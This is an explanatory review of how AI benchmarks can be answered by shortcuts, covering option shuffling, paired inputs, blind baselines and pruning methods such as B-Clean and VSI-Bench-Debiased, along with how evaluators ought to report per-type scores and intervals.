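*Repair Before Reinforce* (2026) shuffled the options in medical questions that require three, four or five linked facts. Its base model's accuracy rose from 90.00% to 90.44% on three-fact questions, from 87.00% to 87.25% on four-fact ones, and from 83.50% to 84.39% on five-fact ones. The average change was below one point for every model. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) instead measured how often shuffling changed a model's answer. It tested small models fine-tuned to pick from a list, and between 31.4% and 54.9% of their answers on MMLU-Pro changed.

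Accuracy can hide such changes because newly correct answers can offset newly wrong ones, as can also happen when an evaluator adds images. On the three-fact questions, accuracy was about 90% in both orders, yet up to a fifth of the answers could have changed. An evaluator should therefore report the share of changed answers for each question type along with the change in accuracy.

In *Consider, Then Choose*, Gemma 4 12B assigned less than 90% probability to its top choice on 7% of questions with two options and 29% with 20. A question type with more options may therefore be more sensitive to option order, even if it tests the same skill.

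Some answers change between runs even when the options stay in the same order. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, ran most of its multiple-choice tests once in the original order and twice with shuffled options. It found that order could affect even leading models and tended to affect smaller ones more. Grok 4's score varied widely on one small benchmark, so the researchers repeated that test without shuffling. The scores varied less, which suggests that option order caused much of the variation.

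*None of the Others* (2025) made a more drastic edit by replacing the correct option in English and Spanish exam questions with "None of the other answers", so a model had to reject every other option. Accuracy fell by 10% to 92.5% of its original value, depending on the model and dataset. GPT-3.5-Turbo lost more than 85%, while o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1-70B lost the least.

The paper interprets large drops in score as a sign of memorization, but they could have other causes. Rejecting every specific option can be harder than recognizing a correct one, and some models scored below chance, perhaps because they had learned that "none of the others" is rarely right. The edited test also has a shortcut, because a program that always picked "none of the others" would score 100%. Using the phrase to replace a wrong option in half the questions and the correct option in the other half would remove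 that shortcut and show whether a model simply avoids the phrase.

An evaluator can change the numbers in a mathematics question and recalculate the answer. If a question about 3 boxes of 12 pencils becomes one about 4 boxes of 13, a model that has memorized "36" will get it wrong. The new arithmetic should be about as hard as the old, since a model could also fail because 4 × 13 is harder for it than 3 × 12.

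### Pairs that differ in one detail

For images and video, the most useful edits produce minimal pairs, which are two nearly identical inputs with different correct answers to the same question. A model that ignores the image or video and always gives the same answer can't get both halves of a pair right. Giving credit only when both answers are correct therefore removes the benefit of knowing which answer is common.

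*How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Movies?* (2025) applies this idea to pairs of claims about films, one true and one false, which a model judges separately. A model that calls every claim false gets half of the claims right but never both in a pair. The paper uses pair accuracy as its main score because simple accuracy can look high when a model does well on false claims but fails on true ones.

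TimeBlind, a benchmark of short videos, is stricter. Each of its 600 items has two near-identical videos and two questions whose answers swap between them. A model must get all four answers right to earn credit, so the chance score is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. *ORDO* (2026), which trains models to follow the order of events, also tested models on TimeBlind with the frames shuffled. Scores fell to 6.7% and 4.2% for two base models and to 10.5% and 7.0% for the versions trained with its method. This suggests that the models' success on TimeBlind depends mostly on the order of the frames, and that recognizing what appears in them isn't enough.

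Scores for complete items can't be compared directly with ordinary accuracy. A model that answers 80% of questions correctly, with independent errors, would get all four answers right on only 41% of items.

*TwinPast* (2026) pairs videos that have different beginnings but identical recent frames, and the answer depends on the beginning. It separates failing to give two different valid answers from giving two but getting at least one wrong. In one result, the model gave different answers in 59.64% of pairs, but both were correct in only 29.87% of those, so its pair accuracy was 17.82%. The first kind of failure occurred on about 40% of pairs and the second on another 42%.

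Different answers may also come from randomness in the model. If the beginning of the video had no influence on the answers, the model would be as likely to swap the two correct answers as to get both right. *TwinPast* therefore checks whether correct pairs are more common than swapped pairs.

A pair can contain a new shortcut if the edit makes one version look unnatural. In *Medical-Checklist*, Limanond, Suganuma and Okatani (2026) built 65,464 tests in which a model sees a medical image and chooses between its real caption and a copy with one medical term changed. They sorted the tests by the kind of term and evaluated four older medical models. The best model, M3AE, scored 61.76% overall, where chance is 50%. It scored 76.22% on diagnostic procedures, 68.70% on body parts and 53.72% on spatial terms.

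Because a program picked the replacement terms at random, most of the altered captions make no medical sense. A model might reject "Arteriography of the chest revealing bilateral pleural effusion" without looking at the image, because arteriography images arteries and isn't normally used to find fluid around the lungs. Limanond and colleagues argue that text alone can't solve the test, partly because LLaVA-Med, the only model in the group built on a large language model, scored just 54.25%. But that score covers only the 48.4% of tests on which LLaVA-Med answered in the required format, and a stronger model might succeed where a weak one failed. Giving a current language model both captions without the image would test the claim directly. Scoring each kind of term separately would show whether M3AE's high score on diagnostic procedures could come from the wording.

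## Removing questions that can be answered by shortcuts

A benchmark designer who finds questions that can be answered by a shortcut can remove them, rewrite them, add questions that balance the answers, or keep them and publish the evidence. Removal is quick and common. MMStar and MMMU-Pro, for example, were both built by first dropping questions that language models answered correctly without the image. But removal makes a benchmark smaller, and it can distort scores on the remaining questions, because the designer has chosen them partly by how models answered.

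### Rewriting, rebalancing and keeping questions

Wang and colleagues prefer to repair a question when a safe edit exists, because medical questions are scarce and deleting every suspect one wastes good material. But an edit can overcorrect. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, studied 11,990 four-option questions that Ukraine published for testing would-be appeal judges. The wrong options often read like implausible law, so he replaced them with correct answers to other questions. On 197 questions, the options-only score of Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 38.6% to 16.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the edit had replaced one pattern with another. A program could exploit the new pattern by ruling out Sonnet's choice, but guessing among the other three options would score only about 28%, so Ovcharov seems too harsh in considering the new version just as exploitable.

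Rebalancing means adding questions with less common answers. Books are nearly always the closer object in CV-Bench's depth questions, so a designer could add photographs in which the books are farther away. This keeps the existing questions but requires new images.

Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, kept the questions and changed only the format. They grouped questions that share a passage, a video or a subject, put all their options into one list, and asked the model to match each question to its answer. On QuALITY, a reading test, each group had five questions and 20 options. Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 70.4% to 46.7%, while the much stronger Gemini 3.8 Flash's score fell only from 95.5% to 92.3%. Pooling the options makes elimination harder but doesn't make the images more necessary. Without the images in MMMU-Pro, models lost 35% of their accuracy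 in the ordinary format and 36% in the pooled one.

Sometimes the best choice is to keep the questions and disclose that models can answer them by shortcuts. Eltahir and colleagues also screened RACE, a set of school reading tests, for questions that models could answer without the passage, and flagged 64.4% of the test questions. Removing those would have left too few questions per passage, so they kept every question and reported that models lost 43% of their accuracy without the passage.

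### Iterative Bias Pruning

Brown and colleagues proposed a procedure for removing questions in batches, called Iterative Bias Pruning. It can use any score for how open each question is to a shortcut, such as the bias score s(x) from a text-only probe. The designer sets the total number of questions to remove (the budget), the batch size and a threshold for stopping early. The procedure then works as follows:

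1. Compute the bias score of every question still in the benchmark.
2. Stop if no score is above the threshold.
3. Remove the batch of questions with the highest scores.
4. Go back to step 1, unless the budget is used up.

The designer has to recompute the probe's scores along the way because removing some questions changes how predictable the others are. Suppose a benchmark has 100 counting questions, and the answer is "2" for 55 of them, "3" for 25 and "4" for 20. A probe that has learned these frequencies will give the "2" questions the highest scores. Removing 50 of those questions at once leaves 5, 25 and 20, so always answering "3" is right 50% of the time, compared with 55% for "2" before. If the designer instead removes ten at a time and retrains the probe after each batch, "2" is no more common than "3" after three batches. Later batches come from more than one group, and the last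 50 questions are split roughly 17, 17 and 16, so always giving the same answer is right at most 34% of the time.

Deleting the questions with the highest bias scores always lowers the average for the rest, so a lower average isn't evidence that pruning worked. When Brown and colleagues increased the number of questions removed from VSI-Bench from 200 to 1,000, the average bias score for the remaining multiple-choice questions fell from 0.337 to 0.270. But removing those 1,000 questions left a fine-tuned model's vision-blind gap unchanged at 12.4 points.

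They therefore compare each pruned benchmark with versions that have lost the same number of questions at random. Random removal shows how much a gap can move just because the benchmark is smaller. On MMMU, they removed the 100 multiple-choice questions on which training had helped the probe most, and the gap for LLaVA-OneVision-7B rose from 6.7 to 7.5 points. In 1,000 random removals of the same size, the gap ranged from 4.6 to 8.8 points, so the small rise isn't evidence that the pruning found shortcuts. This is consistent with the probe having learned little from MMMU. The MMMU result is a weak test of the method, though, because this model's gap also hardly changed when Brown and colleagues removed more than half of VSI-Bench.

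### VSI-Bench-Debiased

Brown and colleagues created their pruned benchmark, VSI-Bench-Debiased, with separate handwritten filters for each question type, not with Iterative Bias Pruning. The filters use statistics such as how close an object's size is to the average for its kind. They removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, or 54%.

The researchers tested their fine-tuned version of LLaVA-Video-7B on both the original and debiased benchmarks. Its blind score fell from 44.7% on the original to 32.0% on the debiased one, while its score with the video fell from 57.1% to 48.7%. The gap therefore grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. The table compares these results with those from other ways of removing questions.

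| Method | Questions kept | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 5,130 | 12.4 |
| Hand-written filters | 2,362 | 16.7 |
| Random removal of 54% | about 2,360 | 12.4 on average |
| Iterative pruning within each type, same share of every type | 2,360 | 14.1 |
| Iterative pruning within each type, same numbers as the filters | 2,362 | 14.5 and 14.7 in two runs |
| Iterative pruning within each answer format | 4,130 | 12.4 |

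The blind score was bound to fall because the filters targeted questions with predictable answers. The comparison with random removal is more informative: the filters widened the gap by about 4 points more than random removal did. For Cambrian-S, which had the highest blind score of the seven models tested, the gap grew from 19.2 to 26.0 points after filtering, compared with 19.4 after random removal. The gaps of the other five models changed by between −0.5 and +2.2 points. Their blind scores were lower to begin with, so removing predictable questions had less room to reduce them.

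Pruning within each type worked better than pruning within each answer format, which ranks all the multiple-choice questions together and all the numerical ones together. The comparison isn't fair, because pruning within formats removed only 19.5% of the questions. But pruning within types is plausibly better, because some types are much more predictable than others, and a ranking that mixes them leads to removing questions mostly from a few types. When Brown and colleagues used the random forest to remove 1,000 questions, they removed 40.1% of those about the order in which objects appear but only 12.2% of those about absolute distance.

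The filters may also have introduced a new pattern. If a filter removes objects whose size is close to average, those that remain are unusually large or small for their kind. A model that guesses the usual size of a chair will then do worse than it would on a representative sample of chairs, much as models did worse on VQA-CP when the common answers changed. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that pruning can create new patterns in the answers. They did not repeat their stress test on the pruned benchmark, but they recommend repeating it before releasing any refined version.

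### How removal changes the mix of questions

The filters also changed the mix of question types. VSI-Bench has three levels of questions about relative direction, such as whether one object is to the left of another, and the filters removed very different shares of each.

| Question type | Original | Kept | Removed (%) | Share of original (%) | Share of debiased (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative direction, easy | 217 | 212 | 2.3 | 4.2 | 9.0 |
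| Relative direction, medium | 378 | 54 | 85.7 | 7.4 | 2.3 |
| Relative direction, hard | 373 | 116 | 68.9 | 7.3 | 4.9 |
| Object size | 953 | 353 | 63.0 | 18.6 | 14.9 |
| Room size | 288 | 200 | 30.6 | 5.6 | 8.5 |

The easy direction questions now count for about twice as much of the overall score, and the medium ones for less than a third as much, so a model's overall scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. Giving each type the same weight in both versions would correct for the mix, but the questions within each type would still differ. The medium direction score is also less precise. At 50% accuracy, its margin of error grows from about 5 points either way to 13.

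Some of the wider gap may come from the new mix of question types, because randomly removing 54% of all questions leaves the mix roughly unchanged and so doesn't control for it. The mix can't be the whole explanation, since pruning the same share of every type also widened the gap, to 14.1 points. A random control that removed as many questions of each type as the filters did would show how much the mix contributed. Brown and colleagues present VSI-Bench-Debiased as a separate benchmark, not a replacement for the original.

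### B-Clean

Asadi and colleagues proposed a stricter method, B-Clean, for comparing a particular group of models. Each model first answers the whole benchmark without images. The evaluator removes every question that at least one model got right, then compares the models on the remaining questions, this time with images. The evaluator can also train a text-only model on the removed questions and remove any others that it can answer.

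Applied to GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro without the optional step, the method removed about three quarters of each benchmark. But a random guess on a five-option question is right 20% of the time, so the chance that three independent guesses all miss is 0.8³, or 51%. The method would therefore remove about 49% of five-option questions even if all three models guessed at random.

The last two columns below compare the actual removals with two calculations. One assumes that all three models guess at random. The other uses their real blind scores but assumes that one model's success on a question is unrelated to another's.

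| Benchmark | Options | Questions | Kept | Removed (%) | Expected from random guessing (%) | Expected from unrelated successes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 5 | 1,042 | 240 | 77.0 | 48.8 | 79.0 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 5 | 2,000 | 514 | 74.3 | 48.8 | 82.3 |
| MMMU-Pro | 4 | 1,730 | 428 | 75.3 | 57.8 | 85.5 |

B-Clean removed far more questions than guessing would, so luck doesn't explain all the removals. If certain questions had shortcuts that all three models could use, the models would tend to get the same questions right, and the total removed would be well below the last column. It is well below for MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro. On MicroVQA, the total is only 2 points lower, so the models' correct answers overlapped little more than unrelated ones would. Many of those removals could be lucky guesses, although the correct answers of models with different knowledge could also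 overlap this little.

### What happens when the filter uses the models' own answers

On the 240 MicroVQA questions that remained, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, down from 61.5% on the full benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 63.5% to 22.1% and Gemini 3 Pro from 68.8% to 23.2%. GPT-5.1 answered about 37 questions correctly, while random guessing would average 48. This shortfall could be chance, but one would also expect it from selection on the outcome, since the questions were chosen by whether the models had already answered them correctly.

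If a model ignores images and always gives the same answer to a given question, B-Clean removes every question it gets right. The model then scores 0% on the remaining questions, although it might score 20% or more on newly written questions of the same kind. A model that ignores images but guesses afresh each time would still score 20%. A real model may repeat some of its answers and change others, so 20% is not the right baseline for it. A better baseline is the model's score on the remaining questions in a second run without images.

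The method's results are more convincing on MMMU-Pro. All three models missed each of the 428 remaining questions without the images but scored between 67.1% and 72.8% with them. If the images had only led the models to switch at random to one of the other three options, the models would have scored about 33%, so the images must have helped a great deal.

The order of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks, but both changes were small and involved only second and third place. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 fell from 76.0% to 67.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 68.0% to 68.2%, which put it ahead by about five questions. On MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 went from 0.4 points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro to 2 points ahead, a lead of about ten questions. Neither new order is reliable. It is more notable that GPT-5.1 lost its 8-point lead on MMMU-Pro, but the cleaned benchmark is too small to show which of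 the two models is better.

Asadi and colleagues say that the method may leave some compromised questions in place, that its scores are not absolute measures, and that nobody should compare them with scores from models outside the group. An outside model would have an unfair advantage because the filter has not removed the questions it guessed correctly by luck. Adding a fourth model to the group would change the benchmark, so every model's scores would have to be recalculated.

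### A medical benchmark with scores below chance

Wang and colleagues ended their audit by building MedQA-MM, a benchmark of 1,000 questions from three of the six datasets they had examined. They chose questions that were difficult and depended on the image, removed or repaired those with shortcuts, and excluded confirmed cases in which a medical device revealed the answer. The final benchmark contains 22.6% of the 4,432 candidates.

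| Condition | Accuracy on MedQA-MM (%) |
|---|---|
| Full input | 26.59 |
| Image plus options | 28.47 |
| Options-only | 12.33 |
| Text-only | 5.21 |

Random guessing would score between 20% and 26%, depending on how many questions came from each dataset. If the text simply contained no clues, models given only the text would score about the same, but the text-only score was 5.21%. The likely explanation is again that the selection process favoured questions that models get wrong when they see only the text.

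This makes the gap between the full and text-only scores hard to interpret. The gap is 21.4 points, compared with 8.67 in the original audit, but adding an image can raise a model's score even if the model doesn't use what the image shows. Suppose a model gets 5% of a set of five-option questions right from the text, and adding an image only makes it guess again at random. Its score will rise to about 20%, a gain of 15 points, even if the image is of the wrong patient. Testing the models with mismatched images would show how much of the gap arises this way. The full-input score is only slightly above chance, so there is little direct evidence that these models can answer the questions by reading the images.

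Selecting questions that models get wrong can also select faulty ones. A question with a wrong answer key may pass every filter, because a model that interprets the image correctly will still be marked wrong. Medical experts reviewed 70 errors on MedQA-MM and judged that the main cause of 29 was a problem with the question or its data, more than for any other cause. The sample is too small and informal to estimate a rate for the whole benchmark, but the result is a reason to have experts check the questions that remain after filtering. Wang and colleagues call the set "shortcut-mitigated" and say it isn't free of shortcuts.

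### Separating removed shortcuts from removed luck

A stricter removal rule drops fewer questions because of lucky guesses. To prepare QuALITY for their experiments, Eltahir and colleagues dropped a question only if at least two of three models answered it correctly without the passage. Random guessing by three models would remove 15.6% of four-option questions under this rule, compared with 57.8% under B-Clean's. The actual models' answers removed 49.7%, so most of the removals were probably not due to luck. When the researchers measured how much QuALITY depends on its passages, they excluded the three screening models because the filter had lowered those models' scores without the passage.

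Repeated runs help in a similar way. Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the answer options for each Ukrainian exam question, eight times with the options shuffled, and removed the questions it got right at least five times. With random guessing, the filter would have removed 2.7% of the questions, or about 330, but it removed 3,862.

However, repetition can't remove every kind of luck. A model may prefer one option for no good reason and choose it all eight times. On a four-option question, that option will be correct a quarter of the time, and the question will then look as if it has a strong shortcut.

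Fresh models, which took no part in the filtering, provide a better test. If lucky guesses caused most of the removals, a fresh model with unrelated preferences should score about 25% on the removed questions from the options alone. Ovcharov tested 12 fresh models on a sample of 200 removed questions, and 11 scored between 51.8% and 78.9%. The table shows options-only scores for Haiku and three of the fresh models.

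| Model | Role | Removed questions (%) | Kept questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Chose the questions | 80.0 | 20.4 |
| GPT-5.6 | Fresh | 78.9 | 51.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Fresh | 73.0 | 32.0 |
| Nova Pro | Fresh | 64.5 | 23.2 |

Models often prefer the same options, which complicates the comparison. Nova Pro chose the same option as Haiku about half the time, so it would do well on the removed questions and badly on the kept ones even if their shared preferences were arbitrary. If they were arbitrary, though, its average over both groups would be about 25%. Its actual average, weighted by group size, is about 37%, so the options must contain real clues.

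GPT-5.6 answered more than half of the kept questions correctly without seeing the question, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Ovcharov tested later, scored 49.3%. Haiku scored only 20.4%, which on its own would have suggested that the filter had removed the shortcuts. Most of the other models scored about what they would get by favouring certain option letters. Ovcharov concludes that filtering with one model doesn't protect a benchmark against a stronger one, and recommends filtering with several models from different companies. His evidence comes from one exam and one filtering model, so other filters may work better.

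The same approach works for trained probes. An evaluator can use one probe to choose which questions to remove, then test the result with a held-out probe, built on a different language model and trained on new folds that keep related questions together. If the first probe's successes were luck, the held-out probe should do no better on the removed questions than on the others. Brown and colleagues tried two language models as probes on VSI-Bench, and the two ranked many of the same questions highest, but far from all. This suggests that much of what a probe flags reflects real shortcuts, but a large part depends on the choice of probe. The evaluator can also train a held-out probe on the remaining questions to look for patterns that the first probe missed or that the removal created.

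These checks are possible only if the designers publish enough about their filter. *HumanSightBench*, a November 2026 test of visual perception, screened its questions by showing them to models without the images. The paper doesn't name the screening models or give the number of questions they removed, and it acknowledges that the effect on the ranking is therefore unknown. If one of the ranked models also did the screening, the filter would have removed the questions that model could guess but kept those that only its competitors could guess.

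## What a published breakdown should contain and how to read one

Readers usually can't run blind tests or edit questions themselves, so they depend on the evaluator to publish enough to show whether a shortcut could explain the score on a question type. Most of that information fits in a table with one row per type. The table below is a template filled in for the invented benchmark from the first section, with invented blind scores and training histories added.

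| Question type | Questions | Metric | Chance | Majority baseline | Blind score | Full score | Gap (points, 95% interval) | Known training on similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 600 | Accuracy | 50% | 75% | 76% | 80% | 4 ± 3 | 50,000 from the same templates |
| Colour | 300 | Exact match | about 0% | 25% | 30% | 50% | 20 ± 6 | None |
| Counting | 100 | Exact match | about 0% | 30% | 29% | 30% | 1 ± 8 | Unknown |

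For a text-only multiple-choice benchmark, the options-only score replaces the blind score. Either score has to come from the same model as the full score, because a weaker model may miss a shortcut that the tested model can use.

Colour is the only question type here with strong evidence that the images help. On yes/no questions the images add about 4 points, but the model was trained on the same templates, so it may do worse on questions worded differently. The counting result is consistent with the images raising the score by 9 points or lowering it by 7, so 100 questions are too few to show whether the images make a difference.

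The interval for a gap depends on how many answers changed, so a reader can't work it out from the two scores alone. In the yes/no row, 54 wrong answers became right with the images and 30 right answers became wrong, which gives a gap of 4 ± 3 points. If 24 had become right and none had become wrong, the gap would still be 4 points, but the interval would be ± 1.6. The evaluator should publish both counts.

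### What belongs beside the table

The evaluator should state who or what assigned the questions to types, and whether this happened before anyone saw the results. Someone who sorts the questions afterwards can try several divisions and keep the one that makes a favoured model look best, perhaps without meaning to. A file of labels dated before the results is enough to rule this out.

How an evaluator scores refusals and blank answers can change a model's score by more than the gap between two models. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 four-option questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines to answer the other 20. Its score is 60% if refusals count as wrong, 75% if they are left out, and 65% if each earns a quarter of a point, the average for a random guess. Reporting the number of refusals for each question type lets readers calculate all three scores.

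The evaluator also needs to state which average the headline score uses, since simple accuracy and the mean-per-type scores can rank models differently. The notes should give the prompt, the limit on answer length and any filter applied to the questions, including the models used for filtering. Finally, the evaluator should publish a file of results for individual questions, so that readers can recalculate nearly everything else.

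### What developers report

Company announcements contain little of what a published breakdown should. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) covers the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. The announcements named 231 benchmarks, of which 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements and 38.5% in the announcement of only one model. A reader who wants to compare two companies' models on counting or chemistry will often find no benchmark that both companies used.

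Developers also describe the same benchmark differently. LiveCodeBench is a test of programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as one. Others listed it under reasoning or agent skills. A category in a company's table may therefore reflect marketing as much as the type of question. The study excludes model cards, the longer technical documents that often accompany a release, so it doesn't show how much detail developers provide there.

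The same study shows that popular benchmarks cover subjects unevenly. GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 very hard multiple-choice science questions, was the second most popular benchmark in the announcements. It is 47% chemistry, 43% physics and 10% biology, so its overall score mostly reflects chemistry and physics. A separate biology score would be very imprecise because it would be based on only about 20 questions. A model that got 18 of 20 right would have a 95% confidence interval from 70% to 97%.

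Scores split by question type can still be useful when one type has a known fault. Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 difficult academic questions. According to Baack and colleagues, the research organisation FutureHouse reported in July 2025 that published research directly conflicted with the answers to about 29% of its text-only chemistry and biology questions. More than 60% of the benchmark's mentions in the 2025 announcements came after that report. With separate subject scores, readers could at least exclude chemistry and biology.

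Safety results can depend on very few benchmarks. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) checked which of 56 benchmarks appeared in recent commercial releases. It lists BBQ, the test of social stereotypes, as the only bias benchmark for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and as one of two for Claude Opus 4.6. Ai2 found that BBQ scores correlate much more closely with general reasoning than with safety, so they are a weak basis for a column labelled "bias".

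In the largest audit of reporting, *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The limit on answer length was missing from 95.6%. This omission matters because a low limit can cut off answers, as Ahmed and colleagues' 128-token limit did in many cases.

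In the audit, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a score reported by only one organisation. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that this threshold ignores random variation, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Some fields may also be missing because the audit's sources did not record them, even though the developer had published them elsewhere.

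### What current guidance recommends

Guidance from researchers and governments supports breakdowns, but much of it covers how to run a test rather than how to interpret the scores. *Measuring what Matters*, the 2025 review of benchmark papers, recommends identifying the components of an ability and measuring each one separately. Of the benchmarks it reviewed, 61.2% defined what they measure as having several components. The review accepts combined scores when no single measure is adequate.

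*Measuring what Matters* also comes close to recommending a blind score. If a task requires world knowledge that the benchmark isn't meant to measure, the paper advises testing that knowledge directly and adjusting the scores. It recommends reporting uncertainty for all main scores, though only 16.0% of the benchmarks it reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science agrees about components in its guidance. It also advises evaluators to inspect questions by hand, check that there are enough of them, and record every prompt change and its effect on the results. The guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results, so an evaluator could follow it carefully and still publish a table that readers misunderstand.

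The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft guide to automated benchmarks in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced that one of the guide's three parts would cover analysis and reporting. In February, NIST released a statistical report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. It distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions that the benchmark represents. Accuracy on the wider set needs a wider interval, and evaluators should specify which accuracy they are reporting.

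The February report also shows what a statistical model can add to a breakdown. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the work, describes results from 22 language models on GPQA Diamond, where chemistry questions were particularly difficult. A language model may score lower on chemistry than on physics because the chemistry questions are harder. Comparing its chemistry score with other models' is a better way to look for a weakness.

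Models can also behave differently on two question types with the same average score. A group of models averaged about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether an argument is logically valid. When asked the same question repeatedly, the models answered more consistently on the table problems than on the fallacies, but their success varied more from one table problem to another.

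Guessing would produce some of that inconsistency. Each question in "Formal Fallacies" has only two possible answers, so correcting 83% for chance gives 66%. The models may have guessed on part of the test, or they may have reasoned unreliably. Collecting several answers to each question, with and without part of the input, would help distinguish guessing from unreliable reasoning.

### Working through a table from 2026

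GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on *ArchitectureIQ*, the benchmark of three-candidate questions about training neural networks, are good practice for reading a breakdown. The last column adds Wilson intervals calculated from the published scores.

| Question type | Questions | Chance | Full score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 170 | 33.3% | 58% | 50% to 65% |
| Optimizer | 168 | 33.3% | 87% | 81% to 91% |
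| Both | 162 | 33.3% | 85% | 79% to 90% |

These numbers support the claims that the model beats random guessing on all three question types and that it did worse on this benchmark's architecture questions than on its optimizer questions, a difference of 29 points with a margin of about 9. The 2-point difference between optimizer questions and those that combine both subjects could easily be chance, since its margin is 7.5 points.

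The majority baseline matters little here if the correct candidate's position is random. Always choosing the most common position would then score about 37% on a question type of this size, slightly above chance because one position will be correct a little more often by luck. A much higher baseline would mean the positions were unbalanced.

The stronger claim that GPT-5.6 Sol understands optimizers better than architectures requires an options-only score for each type. Suppose the model scored 60% on the optimizer questions and 35% on the architecture questions when it saw only the candidates. The rest of the question would have added 27 points on optimizers and 23 on architectures, so most of the apparent difference would come from what the candidates revealed. Options-only scores near 33% on both types would rule out this explanation, but the architecture questions might still be harder.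 Scores from other models on the same two types would help to check whether they are.

Training is another possible explanation, since a reader can't tell whether GPT-5.6 Sol had more practice with optimizer questions.

A comparison with people would be weaker still, because the best human result on the combined questions is based on only 12 answers. If a person got 10 of 12 right, the interval would run from 55% to 95%. That range includes the model's entire interval for that type, so the result wouldn't show whether the person or the model was better.

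### Releasing results for individual questions

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* gives an example of two models that score 83 and 87 on 100 questions. The 95% interval for the first score runs from 74% to 89%. The guidance explains that there may be no statistical reason to think the second model is better, because the two intervals overlap.

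That conclusion is right for 100 questions. Even if the second model got everything right that the first did, plus four more, a fair coin would give a split as uneven as four to zero 12.5% of the time. But overlapping intervals aren't a reliable test. With 500 questions and the same percentages, the intervals would still overlap, yet if the second model got 20 more questions right and missed none that the first got right, that split would be very unlikely by chance. Readers need the results for individual questions to see how many each model got right that the other missed.

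With question-level results, readers can regroup the questions, recalculate an average, or check whether one photograph caused several errors. A shared format makes this easier. Every Eval Ever, a public repository whose data Reuel and colleagues use, stores both overall scores and question-level results. It can also convert the output of several common testing programs to its format.

Reuel and colleagues then give each score a path that includes the benchmark, the subcategory and the metric. One example is GPT-5's score of 99.4% on MATH, a mathematics benchmark. The path shows that the firm Artificial Analysis ran the test and that the score is for a particular part of MATH-500, a smaller version of MATH. A path like this prevents readers from accidentally comparing scores on different questions, but it doesn't show whether the questions have shortcuts.

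Stanford AIMS Lab's *Humanity's Last Exam* page gives question-level results for 19 AI systems on 1,792 questions, but only 39% of the possible results are present, or about seven systems per question. The page ranks systems by their average on the questions for which it has results. Those questions can differ between systems, so a lower rank may reflect harder questions. Two systems, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, average 0%, which could come from a few hard questions. Comparing two systems only on questions that both answered would be fairer.

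One of the two sources of these results, Sup AI, also appears to have an interest in the ranking, since a system called Sup-AI-Ensemble ranks first with 52.2%. That doesn't mean the result is wrong, but under the Canadian guidance, evaluators should disclose this kind of connection.

### What fuller reporting costs

Publishing question-level results can reveal the test questions. The Stanford AIMS Lab page omits the questions' text because access to the benchmark is restricted, but it displays correct answers and extracts from the systems' responses. Some responses restate much of the question, and one reproduces a line of code from it. A safer public file would contain only each question's number and type, the condition, and whether the answer was right, wrong or missing. The evaluator could share the full responses with researchers who agree not to publish them.

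*GardenBench* (2026) describes the same dilemma in legal benchmarks. It cites earlier work which found that most either publish all their code and data, which later models may then train on, or report their findings selectively. Publishing the numbers without the questions is a reasonable compromise, though readers then have to trust the evaluator's labels and answer key.

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada recommends withholding some questions and comparing scores on the public and withheld sets, since a model that trained on the public questions should do better on those. Evaluators may need to withhold a large proportion, it adds, because developers can use the public questions to generate similar ones. This check works poorly for a question type with few questions. If an evaluator releases 40 of 200 counting questions and a model scores about 60%, the difference between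 the two sets has a margin of error of about 17 points. The evaluator would miss a modest advantage from training on the released questions unless they combined several types.

An independent organisation can keep all the questions private and run the models itself. According to Executive Gov's *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*, NIST's testbed uses data that participating developers can't see, and its first phase has three image-analysis tasks for models that handle both images and text. Such an organisation could publish blind scores and counts of changed answers without exposing the questions.

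More rows also give developers more results to choose from. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 60% on each of 12 types, with 100 questions per type. By chance alone, its highest type score will average about 68% and its lowest about 52%. An announcement that quoted only the highest would suggest a strength that doesn't exist. Publishing the complete table lets readers spot this, and also shows real weaknesses that an overall score would hide. Types with few questions should stay in the table, with their question counts and intervals, but their scores shouldn't be used as headline results.

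Running the blind test roughly doubles the number of answers to collect, and running all four conditions quadruples it. The extra runs are often cheaper because their inputs are shorter, but they can still be expensive for models that reason at length. An evaluator who can't afford to test every question type could start with the types behind the main claims. If the main claim is that a model has become better at counting, it makes sense to run the blind test on counting questions before colour questions.
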